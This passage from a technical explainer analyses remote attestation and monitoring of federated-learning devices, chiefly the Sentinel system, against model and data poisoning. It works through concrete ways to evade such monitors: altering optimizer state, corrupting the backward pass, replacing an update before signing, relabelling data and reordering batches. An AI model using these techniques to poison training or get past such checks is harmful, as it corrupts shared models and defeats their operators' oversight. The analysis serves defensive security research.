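| Learning rate, from 0.01 to 1 | Identical to the honest log | 20.00 |

The same holds for a larger model. The program multiplies pixel values by weights and uses the labels to calculate the loss, but its branches depend mainly on the number of batches remaining, the number of layers and the shape of the arrays. An image with a backdoor trigger has the same shape as a clean one, so adding triggers to some of a device's 600 images and relabelling them doesn't change the execution path in any of the 240 steps. A clean dataset and a poisoned one can therefore produce identical logs.

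Many models test individual values, for example to replace every negative number in an array with zero, but libraries usually do this with arithmetic on whole arrays rather than a separate branch for each number. They also usually do it in compiled code, which a log of the training script would leave out.

Breaking in can also leave traces. Cheng and colleagues reproduced a data-only attack that steals a private key from ProFTPD, a file server. The attack needed more than 1,000 commands in one session, while ordinary sessions in their comparison data averaged 41. They also examined 14 programs with buffer overflows, bugs that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. In five of them, the overflow also affected variables that decide branches. A verifier can use such clues only if the recorder covers the exploited code and the verifier knows what normal behaviour looks like.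 The clues don't help if someone relabels the images before the training program starts.

### Branches that depend on the data

Some training programs do contain branches that depend on the loss or the gradient:

- **Early stopping** ends training once the loss stops improving.
- **Gradient clipping** shrinks a gradient that exceeds a set limit.
- **Loss scaling** helps when a program uses low-precision numbers. The program multiplies the loss by a large factor so that small gradients do not round to zero. It then checks whether any gradient has become too large to represent, and if so it skips the optimizer call and lowers the factor.

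Such a branch reveals a little about the data, but not much. Suppose the training program clips any gradient larger than 20 in either direction. The honest gradient is −18, so no clipping takes place. If the attacker changes the correct answer from 9 to −9, the gradient is 90 and the log shows a clip. But an honest device whose correct answer really is 14 has a gradient of −48 and also clips, so a clip is not a sign of poisoning. And if the attacker changes the answer to 3, the gradient is 18 and the log doesn't change. (Some programs clip by multiplying every gradient by a factor that is never more than 1. That takes no branch, so even the false answer of −9 would leave no trace.)

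Early stopping does not expose the false answer of 3 either. The model first predicts 6, which is 3 away from both the true answer and the false one, so the loss starts at 9 in both runs. After one step it is about 6.05 in both, and it stays equal at every later step because both errors shrink at the same rate. Any stopping rule based on the loss would end the honest and poisoned runs at the same point.

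An attacker could also exploit these branches. If the program uses loss scaling, the expected graph must include a path that skips the optimizer call, since honest runs sometimes take it. Malware could then trigger the skip by overwriting a gradient with too large a value. The log would show how many steps the device skipped, but the server would need evidence about the gradients to tell whether the skips were genuine.

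## Monitoring data, hyperparameters, weights, gradients and loss

Overwriting the gradient leaves the execution path unchanged, so the recorder has to monitor the gradient itself to detect the change. One method compares the variable's value at two moments, another logs the program's inputs so the verifier can repeat the calculation, and Sentinel's method checks which operation changed the variable.

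### Comparing each read with the last write

OAT, which produces the compact traces described above, also checks key variables. Sun and colleagues set a simple rule: whenever the program reads a key variable, the value must equal the one that the program last wrote to it. OAT's compiler adds reporting code at every instruction that is supposed to write or read the variable. In the overwritten-gradient case, the check would work like this:

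1. The backward pass writes −18, and the recorder stores a copy in TrustZone.
2. Malware changes the gradient in ordinary memory to 18. The recorder's copy is still −18.
3. When the optimizer reads the gradient, the recorder compares 18 with −18 and sets a flag.
4. The signed report contains the flag and the variable's address, and the verifier rejects the update.

The mismatch reveals the malicious write, so the recorder doesn't have to capture the write itself, and much less reporting code is needed. Older tools check whether each instruction may access the memory address it uses, so they must cover memory accesses throughout the program. In a remote-control program that Sun and colleagues tested, that approach needed 842 checks, while OAT needed 57. Across their five test programs, OAT needed 74% fewer checks on average.

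The device also does the comparison, so the values never leave it. Sun and colleagues chose this to reduce communication and protect privacy, and both reasons apply to federated learning.

The rule depends on the recorder storing only legitimate writes. If an attacker diverts the program into an approved write instruction with a value of 18 ready, the recorder will store 18 as the correct gradient, so OAT also needs its path check. A bug can have a similar effect. Suppose an approved write instruction in `load` writes past the end of the batch and into the gradient, which sits next to it in memory. OAT tracks the bounds of each array so that a write meant for the batch can't update the stored copy of the gradient.

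The number of values is a harder problem for training. OAT checks each element of an array separately, and Sun and colleagues' programs had only 4 to 20 key variables. MobileNetV3-Small, a compact image classifier, has about 1.5 million weights in its standard form with ten output classes. On Sun and colleagues' board, recording a write took 11.04 microseconds and checking a read took 2.03, plus 45 for each trip into the Secure world and back. At that rate, writing and reading every weight once would add more than two and a half minutes to a single training step.

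Geden and Rasmussen, in *Hardware-assisted Remote Runtime Attestation for Critical Embedded Systems*, propose a way to check arrays without storing full copies of them. A separate hardware module monitors the traffic between processor and memory. It keeps exact copies of simple variables but only a short checksum of each array, which it recomputes when the program next reads the array. A training recorder could do something similar in software by hashing the whole gradient array when the backward pass ends and again when the optimizer starts.

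Geden and Rasmussen's own module would not work well for training. It requires the program to read an array's elements in the same order it wrote them, and fast matrix arithmetic often reads them in a different order. It also doesn't check data inside dynamically linked libraries (separate files of compiled code that a program loads when it runs), where training libraries do most of their arithmetic.

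### Logging inputs so that the verifier can repeat the run

An unchanged value can still be wrong if the program calculated it incorrectly. *DIALED* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik, 2021), a system for very small microcontrollers, lets the verifier check the calculation itself. It logs the program's path and every data input, and the verifier then uses the log to emulate the run step by step.

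DIALED defines an input as any value that the program reads from outside its stack, the area of memory that holds a function's local variables. Sensor readings, network messages and global variables all count. The added code checks the address of every read and logs the value if the address lies outside the stack. It also logs the arguments passed to the program at the start. The verifier can work out everything else from the code and the path.

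De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues illustrate this with a medicine pump. The global variable that specifies the pump's output port is stored in memory just after an array of settings. An attacker sends a new setting of 0 with an index just past the end of the array, which overwrites the port variable. The program then follows its normal path but delivers no medicine. The log contains the bad index, so the emulation reproduces the overflow and the verifier can see which instruction caused it.

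For device A's step, the inputs would be the starting weight of 2, the learning rate of 0.01, and the training example, with x = 3 and a correct answer of 9. The verifier can use these to compute the gradient of −18 and the new weight of 2.18, but it then has the training example, which is A's private data.

The size of the log and the data is another obstacle. DIALED's log stays short because the programs it targets read few inputs and work mostly on local variables. Training programs usually keep their large arrays outside the stack, so DIALED would count every read of a weight or a pixel as an input. The target microcontrollers have 4 to 16 KB of data memory, while 256 of the clothing images in PyTorch's tutorial take up about 200 KB before training starts.

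### Sentinel's rules for changing a variable

Sentinel has to avoid both problems because its server must not see the data and each report must be small enough to send every round. Zhang and colleagues divide key variables into static ones, which must not change during training, and dynamic ones, which only the right operation may change. The table lists the rules and what a server could compare each variable to without seeing the private data.

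| Variable | What may change it during training | What the server could compare it to |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and batch size | Nothing | The values it prescribed |
| Loaded dataset | Nothing | Nothing, unless the device registered the data earlier |
| Weights | The optimizer step | The weights it sent and the update it received |
| Gradients | The backward pass | Nothing |
| Loss | The forward pass | Nothing |

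The device makes the static variables read-only before training begins. The memory protection should then block malware from changing the learning rate from, say, 0.01 to 1. If the malware changes the rate before the lock takes effect, the server can detect that the reported value differs from the one it prescribed.

The lock on the dataset provides weaker evidence because the server has no record of what the data should be. The lock can establish that the labels did not change after the program loaded them, but not that they were correct at that point.

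For a dynamic variable, the server checks whether each change followed a valid dependency. For example, it rejects the update if the gradient changed between the backward pass and the optimizer step without a permitted operation.

The rules have to fit the actual training program. Many programs reset the gradients to zero before each backward pass, and some clip them afterwards, so a rule that permitted only the backward pass to change a gradient would reject honest devices. Some programs also lower the learning rate as training proceeds, so the operator would have to treat the learning rate as a dynamic variable and specify the permitted schedule.

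It is less clear how Sentinel would detect a change that bypasses the training script. The reporting code in the interpreter records the instructions that modify key variables, but malware that exploits a bug in a compiled library can write to the gradient's memory without going through the interpreter. The recorder could detect this by comparing values, as OAT does. Zhang and colleagues say that Sentinel also verifies key variables before important steps, but they don't say what it compares. Memory protection could block the write, but only if it can distinguish malware from the backward pass, which has to write to the same memory.

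### Three ways to get a gradient of 18

A gradient of 18 sends A's weight to 1.82 however it arose. Suppose an attacker can produce it in any of these ways:

- **Overwriting the result:** the backward pass correctly computes −18, and malware then changes it to 18.
- **Corrupting the calculation:** malware changes the prediction error from −3 to 3 while the backward pass is running. The backward pass then computes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 and writes it itself.
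- **Changing the label:** someone changes the correct answer from 9 to 3 before the program loads the data. The error really is 3, and the backward pass correctly computes 18.

A verifier therefore needs to check separately which operation wrote the gradient, whether the gradient is arithmetically correct for the data the program used, and whether those data were genuine.

| Attack | Did the backward pass write the value? | Is the arithmetic correct? | Are the data genuine? |
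|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the result | No | No | Yes |
| Corrupting the calculation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changing the label | Yes | Yes | No |

Sentinel's published check mainly tests where a value came from. It can catch the overwritten result if the recorder detects the change, but it would miss the corrupted calculation, which satisfies the rule for gradients because the backward pass wrote the value. Checking the loss would not help either, since the squared error is 9 whether the error is −3 or 3. OAT could catch the corrupted calculation if the prediction error were also on its list of key variables, because the value the backward pass read would differ from the value the program had written.

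Zhang and colleagues argue that tampering during the backward pass would show up as an inconsistency in later layers, because each layer's gradient depends on the results before it. But the later layers calculate their gradients from the altered value, so their results agree with it. A verifier would have to recompute the altered layer's gradient from its original inputs to find the inconsistency. If malware tampers with the gradients after the backward pass has finished, there are no later layers in which an inconsistency could appear.

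The server can't do that recomputation without the private data. If the device takes a single plain gradient step, the server can work out the gradient from the update, since (2 − 1.82) / 0.01 = 18. But it can't tell whether 18 is right, because an honest device whose only example has x = 1 and a correct answer of −7 would get the same gradient. If the device takes many steps, the server can't recover the individual gradients.

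If the device sent its intermediate values, the server could check more of the arithmetic, but it could also learn the data. Suppose an honest A reports a loss of 9 and a gradient of −18. The server knows that the weight was 2. A loss of 9 means that the prediction was off by 3 in either direction, and dividing the gradient by twice that error gives x. The training example is therefore either x = 3 with an answer of 9, or x = −3 with an answer of −9. The server has recovered A's only record, except for its sign, from two numbers. Checking the arithmetic without this leak requires another method, such as a zero-knowledge proof or replay by a party allowed to see the data.

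Evidence that the data are genuine has to start before training. In SLAPP, by Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, the device first proves that it has emptied its dataset. Each new record must then come from a proven run of the approved sensor function, and the Secure world keeps a hash of the dataset after each addition. Before training, it hashes the dataset again and compares the two. If malware has changed a stored reading in the meantime, the hashes differ and the Secure world won't sign the result.

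Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes demonstrated this with a small model that forecasts electricity use from 120 hourly meter readings. The method suits data that come straight from a sensor. It can't establish that a person labelled an image correctly, or that the sensor was measuring what it was supposed to.

### What the size of Sentinel's reports suggests

Zhang and colleagues don't describe the format of Sentinel's variable record, but the sizes of the reports suggest that it contains events rather than full arrays of values. They trained MobileNetV3-Small on a Raspberry Pi using FMNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The table compares the size of the reports with the size of the images, at one byte per pixel for each colour channel.

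| Images used | Report, FMNIST | Report, CIFAR-10 | Raw images, FMNIST | Raw images, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.28 KB | 29.28 KB | 50 KB | 197 KB |
| 128 | 59.08 KB | 59.08 KB | 100 KB | 393 KB |
| 256 | 118.69 KB | 118.69 KB | 201 KB | 786 KB |

The reports are the same size for both datasets, although a CIFAR-10 image contains almost four times as much data. Even the largest report is smaller than the images it is based on, and far smaller than the model. Assuming the standard ten-class version, the model's 1.5 million weights at four bytes each take up about 6.1 MB, roughly 50 times the size of that report. A full set of gradients for one step would take up another 6.1 MB.

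The reports grow by about 0.47 KB per image, so the recorder seems to log something for each image or small group of images. That would be enough space for a list of operations and a few hashes, which are typically 32 bytes each, so the sizes don't rule out hashes of the weights or gradients. Hashes would let the server check that a value stayed the same between two points. But the server couldn't tell whether a hashed gradient was right without knowing the correct value, so its evidence would still be about the gradient's origin.

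The server's checking time also suggests that its program reads through a list rather than repeating the training. The server checked the largest MobileNet reports in about 6 milliseconds, while the training took over 15 seconds on the Raspberry Pi. The server has a faster processor, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Choosing the variables

A rule about who may change a variable protects only the variables it lists. OAT's compiler automatically lists those that determine which branch the program takes, but the programmer has to mark others that matter to the result, such as the command sent to a robot arm. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues object that this relies on the same programmers whose mistakes let attackers in. DIALED avoids the problem by logging all inputs.

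OAT traces dependencies so that the programmer has fewer variables to mark. If the programmer marks one variable, the compiler adds every variable that can influence it, then every variable that can influence those, until it finds no more. It also adds pointers through which the program could change these variables.

This is a good way to draw up a list for training. The operator can start from the returned weights and work backwards through the program. The weights depend on the gradients, the learning rate and the optimizer's stored values. The gradients depend on the batch, which depends on the raw data, the preprocessing and the random choice of examples. Sun and colleagues designed OAT for small devices whose entire software goes through OAT's compiler, so an automatic tool would have trouble following these links through a training script and several compiled libraries, but the operator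 can trace the main ones by hand.

The resulting list is longer than the one Zhang and colleagues give for Sentinel, which consists of hyperparameters, the dataset, weights, gradients and loss. They present these as examples, so an operator could add to them, but several omissions would matter.

**Optimizer state.** Zhang and colleagues' simulated devices train with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for each weight, one of past gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). In simplified form, its update is:

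w ← w − η × m / √v

Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero. On the first step, this makes m / √v equal to −18 / 18 = −1 for device A, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the weight moves from 2 to 2.01. Now suppose malware changes the stored average of past gradients from 0 to 4 just before that step. With Adam's usual settings, the new average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−18) = 1.8, which the correction scales up to 18. The weight then moves to 1.99, even though the gradient is still −18, the learning rate hasn't changed, and the correct optimizer routine wrote the new weight. Alkharsh and colleagues address this by including the optimizer's state, as well as the model's, in the state that the evidence must match. The server can make this easier by having every device reset its optimizer at the start of a round, so that the server knows the correct starting values.

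**Random seed.** Training programs use random numbers to choose or shuffle examples, and the seed determines which numbers they get. Suppose a device holds both A's and B's examples and trains on one of them at random. An honest run returns 2.18 or 1.98, depending on the seed. An attacker who can choose the seed can try several and keep the one that gives the result they want. The server can prevent this by prescribing the seed or deriving it from the round's challenge. In Alkharsh and colleagues' scheme, the written training policy can specify the randomness and the rules for forming batches.

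**Preprocessing.** Before the model uses an image, the program may resize it or rescale its pixel values. It often does this to a fresh copy each time it loads a batch, so locking the original dataset doesn't protect the values the model receives. If malware changes a scaling factor from 1 to −1, device A's input becomes −3. The model predicts −6, the gradient is 90, and A returns 1.10. Changing the answer from 9 to −9 would give the same result, but here the stored data are unchanged.

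**Normalisation statistics.** Many image models, including MobileNet, contain layers that rescale their inputs using a mean and a variance. During training, these layers usually use the current batch's statistics and update a running average for later use. The forward pass, not the optimizer, updates these averages, so Sentinel's rule for weights doesn't fit them. Malware can change them without affecting the loss or gradients during training, and the damage appears only when someone uses the finished model. For example, a finished model that subtracts a stored mean of 0 from its input and multiplies by 2.18 predicts 6.54 for an input of 3. If malware has changed the mean to 3, the model predicts 0. Devices often return these averages along with the weights, and the averages then need their own rule.

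Most of these additions are small. The seed and the preprocessing settings are usually a few numbers that the server can prescribe. Adam's state is larger, with two values for every weight, so the recorder would need to hash it as a whole rather than check each value.

### Between the last optimizer step and the signature

Even if every training step is honest, malware can change the result before it reaches the part of the TEE that signs it. Suppose the optimizer writes a weight of 2.18, the program copies it into a buffer for sending, and malware changes the copy to 8.02. The original weight is still 2.18, so a monitor that watches only that variable will not detect the change. If the TEE then signs the buffer's contents, the report will contain an honest trace, an honest variable record and a malicious update, all under a valid signature.

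Sentinel's signature protects the update only after the TEE has signed it. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how the update reaches the TEE, or whether the TEE compares it with the weights from the last optimizer step. Sentinel may therefore be open to this attack, depending on how the operator implements the handover.

SLAPP leaves no time for the replacement. The Secure world turns off interrupts so that other software can't run, then calls the training function. When the function finishes, it passes its result directly to the Secure world, which signs it before turning interrupts back on. In Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes's test, the training itself took about three seconds for a model with one layer of eight neurons.

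A Raspberry Pi that runs an ordinary operating system can't easily stop everything else while it trains a larger model. For devices that have to keep responding to other tasks, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes suggest a variation that leaves interrupts on, but has the Secure world lock the program's code, the data it is using and the table the processor uses to handle interrupts.

Sentinel could instead treat the handover as one more read of the weights, following OAT's rule. The recorder would hash the weights as soon as the last optimizer step finishes, and the TEE would sign the update only if its hash matched:

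H(update) = H(weights after the last step)

In the example, the hash of 8.02 would not match the hash of 2.18, so the TEE would not sign. The recorder could instead put the hash of the final weights in the signed report and leave the comparison to the server, which receives the update anyway. Either way, the memory has to stay protected until the recorder has finished hashing, or malware could change the weights first.

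The comparison works directly only if the device returns the weights exactly as the optimizer produced them. Some systems instead return the difference from the starting weights, or compress the update to save bandwidth. For device A, the difference is 0.18, whose hash doesn't match that of 2.18 even in an honest run. Either the TEE must do the conversion, or the server must reverse it before comparing hashes. Lossy compression can't be reversed exactly, so it must take place inside the TEE or under the same monitoring as the training.

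## What the attack tests on monitored training showed

In principle, Sentinel should catch a swapped optimizer, but it may or may not catch an update that malware replaces just before it is signed. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a federation of 100 devices, which trained on FMNIST and CIFAR-10 for 30 rounds of five local epochs each. Every device held the same number of images. In the even split, each device had images from all ten classes, and in the uneven split, each had images from only five, picked at random.

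On the compromised devices, malware either redirected the program to a malicious optimizer or left the path alone and replaced the honest update with a malicious one. Zhang and colleagues used each method once to plant a backdoor and once to ruin the model's accuracy, which makes four attacks. They compared Sentinel with six ways of combining updates without a monitor:

| Rule | What the server does with the updates |
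|---|---|
| FedAvg | Averages them all |
| Krum | Adopts the single update that lies closest to its neighbours |
| Coordinate median | Takes the median of each weight separately |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest few values of each weight and averages the rest |
| Bulyan | Shortlists updates with Krum, then averages the values of each weight that lie nearest the median |
| FLTrust | Trains on a small clean dataset of its own, and gives more say to updates that point in the same direction as its result |

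*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the last rule because the other filters can only compare updates with each other. FLTrust also scales every update to the same size and ignores any that point away from the server's own update. Fewer than 100 clean examples were enough in the paper's tests, but someone has to collect and label them.

### Results

For the backdoors, Zhang and colleagues report the attack success rate, which here means the share of test images with the trigger that the finished model assigned to the attacker's class. With Sentinel, this rate was 0% in all eight targeted tests. The table shows the four tests that used unevenly split data.

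| Rule | Redirected optimizer, FMNIST | Redirected optimizer, CIFAR-10 | Replaced update, FMNIST | Replaced update, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 18.4% | 38.5% | 70.5% | 67.8% |
| Krum | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Coordinate median | 59.0% | 59.5% | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.0% | 44.0% | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Bulyan | 81.0% | 76.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| FLTrust | 49.5% | 28.3% | 5.0% | 26.5% |
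| Sentinel | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy on normal test images would not have exposed these backdoors. In the last column, FedAvg's model scored 63.2% with a working backdoor, and Sentinel's scored 63.0% without one.

Sentinel's lead was much smaller against the untargeted attacks, where Zhang and colleagues measured only accuracy. On unevenly split FMNIST, the redirected optimizer reduced Krum's accuracy to 5.0%, which is worse than guessing, and FedAvg's to 56.0%, but FLTrust still reached 88.5%, against 89.2% for Sentinel. Across the eight untargeted tests, Sentinel beat FLTrust by 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points. A server that already has a clean dataset would gain little from the monitor against attacks of this kind.

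Another method was more accurate than Sentinel in three of the eight tests of untargeted attacks, all three on CIFAR-10, although Zhang and colleagues write that Sentinel had the highest accuracy under these attacks. With the redirected optimizer and evenly split data, for example, the coordinate median scored 68.5% and Sentinel 67.2%. The gaps are small, and the paper mentions no repeat runs of these tests, so the results don't establish a ranking.

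Krum's reported results on CIFAR-10 with the replaced update, 88.5% on the even split and 84.0% on the uneven split, are hard to believe. No other rule got above 69.0% on that dataset in any test, and Krum reached only 45.0% to 50.5% in the targeted tests. An attack should not make a model this much better. Both numbers are close to Krum's FMNIST results in the same test, 88.3% and 85.5%, so someone may have copied the wrong figures. Results in *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) also suggest that the CIFAR-10 numbers are wrong. The paper reports 86.6% with plain averaging but only 46.9% with Krum for a different model trained on unevenly split CIFAR-10.

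### Why the filters did so badly

Plain averaging resisted the backdoors better than Krum, the coordinate median and Bulyan in all eight targeted tests, and better than the trimmed mean in seven, even though those four rules are designed to resist attacks. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues based their attacks on two published attacks on Krum. Cao and colleagues explain that the untargeted one belongs to a family that an attacker can tune to whichever rule the server uses.

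A small example shows how such an attack can work. Suppose five honest devices return weights of 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, and two compromised devices both return 1.7. With seven updates and two suspected attackers, Krum scores each update by adding the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. For each compromised device, the squared distances are 0 (to the other compromised device), 0.01 and 0.01, for a score of 0.02. No honest device scores below 0.06. Krum therefore adopts 1.7 as the new global weight, while plain averaging gives 1.91, much closer to the honest average of 2.0.

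This works so well only when the honest weights are spread out, as they are when devices hold different data. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes the same weakness in Krum, which can treat a malicious update in the middle as the consensus when honest updates scatter.

Krum does much better against attacks that are not tailored to it. Heyi Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. Across their data-poisoning attacks on handwritten digits, the average attack success rate was 76.7% with plain averaging, 29.1% with Krum and 27.8% with Bulyan. The 99.9% in Sentinel's tests therefore shows how badly Krum can do against a tailored attack, but it is a poor estimate of how well filters work in general.

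Results on the effect of uneven data are also mixed. In Sentinel's targeted tests, attacks succeeded more often against every filter on the uneven split than on the even one. Heyi Zhang and colleagues found no clear trend for data poisoning, and the survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which some backdoors became weaker as the devices' data diverged.

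The two methods of attack are also hard to compare. FedAvg receives only the update, so whether malware produced it by redirecting the program or by overwriting the result can't affect how FedAvg handles it. Yet the attack success rate against FedAvg on unevenly split FMNIST was 18.4% for one method and 70.5% for the other. The attacks must have differed in what they sent, or in how many devices sent it.

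### What the 0% rests on

Once the server excludes every compromised device, the model is never exposed to the trigger and can't learn to respond to it. The 0% therefore follows almost automatically from perfect detection, and the main question is how reliably Sentinel detects an attack. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many devices were compromised or how many of them the server flagged.

The attack success rate of exactly 0.0% in all eight tests looks slightly too low, because even a model without a backdoor will put some images in the attacker's chosen class by mistake. In one CIFAR-10 test, Sentinel's model was 65.7% accurate. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would put about 4% of images in the attacker's class. The 0.0% rates could be real if there were few triggered images, or Zhang and colleagues may have counted excluded attacks as failed without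 measuring them.

The reported results also don't include a false-rejection rate, the share of honest devices that the server excludes by mistake. This rate matters because a server could stop the backdoor by rejecting nearly every device. Sentinel's good accuracy shows that enough honest updates got through, but a small number could be enough. Even if the server had kept only 20 devices, each with five of the ten classes, the chance that none of them held a given class would be one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

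False rejections matter more as compromised devices become rarer. Suppose 1,000 devices in a fleet of a million are compromised, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The server would then reject 9,990 honest devices to remove the 1,000 compromised ones.

The hardware is another reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments on a server with a graphics card and three Raspberry Pi boards, so the server presumably simulated most of the 100 devices. Simulated devices have no TrustZone recorder. The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence of what happens when a server drops the right devices than of whether the recorder can identify them.

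The attacks were also easy for this monitor to catch, because both methods break rules that it explicitly checks. The paper doesn't specify when the malware replaced the update, so we can't tell from the test whether Sentinel would detect a swap made just before the update was signed.

The tests included attacks designed to beat Krum but none designed to beat Sentinel. This is a common fault. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% relied on simple attacks. It recommends attacks tailored to the defence under test. Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust this way, giving the attacker full knowledge of the rule and the honest updates. The model still remained accurate on handwritten digits with 60% of the devices compromised.

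An attacker who knew Sentinel's rules could exploit gaps in them, for instance by altering Adam's stored averages or corrupting the backward pass while it runs. The simplest attack would be to poison the data and leave the program unchanged. Zhang and colleagues list data poisoning among the attacks that Sentinel mitigates, but none of the four attacks they tested ran an unmodified program on poisoned data.

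### How many devices an attacker controls

Without the number of compromised devices, it is also hard to judge how much anyone needs the monitor. Khan and colleagues call 20% of devices a common benchmark. If Sentinel's tests used a similar share, they simulated a fairly extreme situation. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that compromising 25% of the phones that run Google's keyboard would mean controlling about 250 million phones.

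Untargeted attacks did much less damage at the shares of compromised devices they consider realistic for very large fleets. When 0.1% of devices trained on poisoned data, plain averaging lost 1.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Model poisoning by only 0.01% of devices lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. With robust aggregation rules, accuracy usually fell by less than one point even when 1% of devices were compromised. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, reached a similar conclusion and extended it to backdoors, several of which became weak or unstable under practical conditions. One reason is that the server picks devices at random. If it picks 10 out of 100 each round, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of having at least four devices picked has to control 71 of the 100.

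These results don't apply directly to Sentinel's intended users. A military fleet may consist of a few hundred identical devices with the same flaws. The monitor is most useful there, because filters depend on an honest majority and uneven data reduces the share of attackers they can tolerate. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) cites a proof that this share can fall well below half.

### Using a monitor and a filter together

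Zhang and colleagues present Sentinel as a complement to statistical filters, which makes sense because the two check different things. The table shows how each would treat device A, assuming the recorder works.

| What device A does | Monitor | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a malicious optimizer but returns an ordinary-looking update | Rejects | Accepts |
| Copies another device's update without training | Rejects | Accepts |
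| Trains honestly on unusual data | Accepts | May reject |
| Trains correctly on poisoned data and returns an unusual update | Accepts | May reject |
| Trains correctly on poisoned data and returns an ordinary-looking update | Accepts | Accepts |

A monitor can also reduce the number of attackers the filter has to handle. Suppose 20 of 100 devices are compromised, and the server uses a trimmed mean that drops the ten highest and ten lowest values of each weight. If all 20 attackers push a weight upwards, ten of their values survive the trimming. But if the monitor has already excluded 15 of them for tampering with the program, the trimming can remove the other five.

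Working in two stages has some indirect support. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* cites recent evidence that excluding suspicious updates and then combining the rest with a robust rule works particularly well against poisoning, but both stages in that work are statistical. Zhang and colleagues do not clearly report testing a monitor followed by a filter. They write that Sentinel "integrates robust aggregation", but their formula for combining the accepted updates is a plain average.

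If the server runs a strict filter such as Krum on the updates that passed the monitor, it will again discard updates from honest devices with unusual data, which is the problem monitoring was supposed to solve. A cap on the size of each update is gentler. With a cap of 0.2 on how far device A may move the weight from 2, an honest 2.18 is unchanged and a malicious 8.02 shrinks to 2.20. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on unevenly split CIFAR-10, such a cap left accuracy at 86.6%, the same as plain averaging, while Bulyan reduced it to 81.1%.

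A cap blocks only updates above its limit, and George, Mishra and Abidin (2026) note in *PoCoFL* that harmful updates can stay within such bounds. For example, the false answer of 3 moves A's weight by exactly 0.18, the same distance as an honest step, so it passes both the cap and the monitor.

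## Poisoned data that correct training code accepts

The false answer of 3 passes the monitor because the program processes it the same way as a true one. The same happens with a realistic dataset. Suppose a device holds 600 clothing images, 60 of which show sandals, and someone relabels those 60 as boots before the program loads them. The device then trains for its usual 240 steps.

An update trained on poisoned data can pass all of these checks and still push the global model towards classifying sandals as boots. The server receives a valid signature over a fresh challenge. The trace contains 240 forward passes, 240 backward passes and 240 calls to the right optimizer. The learning rate and batch size match the prescribed values, the dataset didn't change after the program locked it, and the permitted operation produced every loss, gradient and weight.

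### Before and after loading

Whether Zhang and colleagues' lock on the loaded dataset can prevent a change to the data depends on when the change happens. The table shows this for device A, which returns 1.82 if its answer changes from 9 to 3 at any point before training.

| When the answer changes | Does the lock prevent it? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| When a person or sensor first records it | No | Nothing on the device |
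| While the file is in storage | No | A hash of the file from before the change |
| After loading, but before the lock | No | A hash taken during loading |
| After the lock | Yes, if the memory protection works | Not needed |

The lock is also harder to apply in the many training programs whose datasets don't fit in memory. These programs read each batch from storage when they need it, so a change to the files halfway through training can still affect later batches. The operator then has to protect the files as well, or have the recorder check the hash of each image as the program reads it.

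### Harm from genuine examples

Besides adding false labels or triggers to examples, an attacker can do damage by deleting some examples and leaving the rest unaltered. Suppose one device holds both A's example (x = 3, answer 9) and B's (x = 1, answer 1), and uses them together in one batch. The gradients are −18 and 2, so their average is −8 and the device returns 2.08. If someone deletes B's example first, the device returns 2.18, and if someone deletes A's, it returns 1.98. The trace may show fewer batches, but devices hold different numbers of examples, so the server would notice only if it knew how many the device should have.

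Someone can falsify data without access to the files, by holding a printed picture in front of a camera or warming a thermometer by hand. The sensor works properly and the software stores its readings, but the dataset is wrong from the start. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, consider a related problem at water plants, where an operator might train a shared intrusion detector on invented sensor data. They point out that the server can't distinguish the resulting update from an honest one.

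### The same data in a different order

Training programs usually choose batches at random, and the order affects the result slightly even when nobody interferes. Suppose the device with both examples trains on one at a time, starting from w = 2. If A's example comes first, the weight moves to 2.18 and then back to 2.1564. If B's comes first, it moves to 1.98 and then up to 2.1636. For two steps with a squared loss, the result is:

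w_final = w − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²h₂g₁

g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the first and second examples at the starting weight, and h₂ is how fast the second example's gradient changes with the weight. The middle term is the same in either order. The last term is 0.01² × 2 × (−18) = −0.0036 if A's example comes first, and 0.01² × 18 × 2 = 0.0036 if B's does.

The effect can grow much larger over thousands of steps if an attacker picks the order. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, tested this on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic. They changed no images, articles or labels. The table gives test accuracy for four ways of choosing the order.

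| How the attacker supplied the data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (no attack) | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| The same batches in a different order | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Examples regrouped into new batches | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

These figures come from each model's best epoch. For the regrouped images, that was the first epoch, when the attacker was still only observing the data. In almost all later epochs, the image models did no better than guessing.

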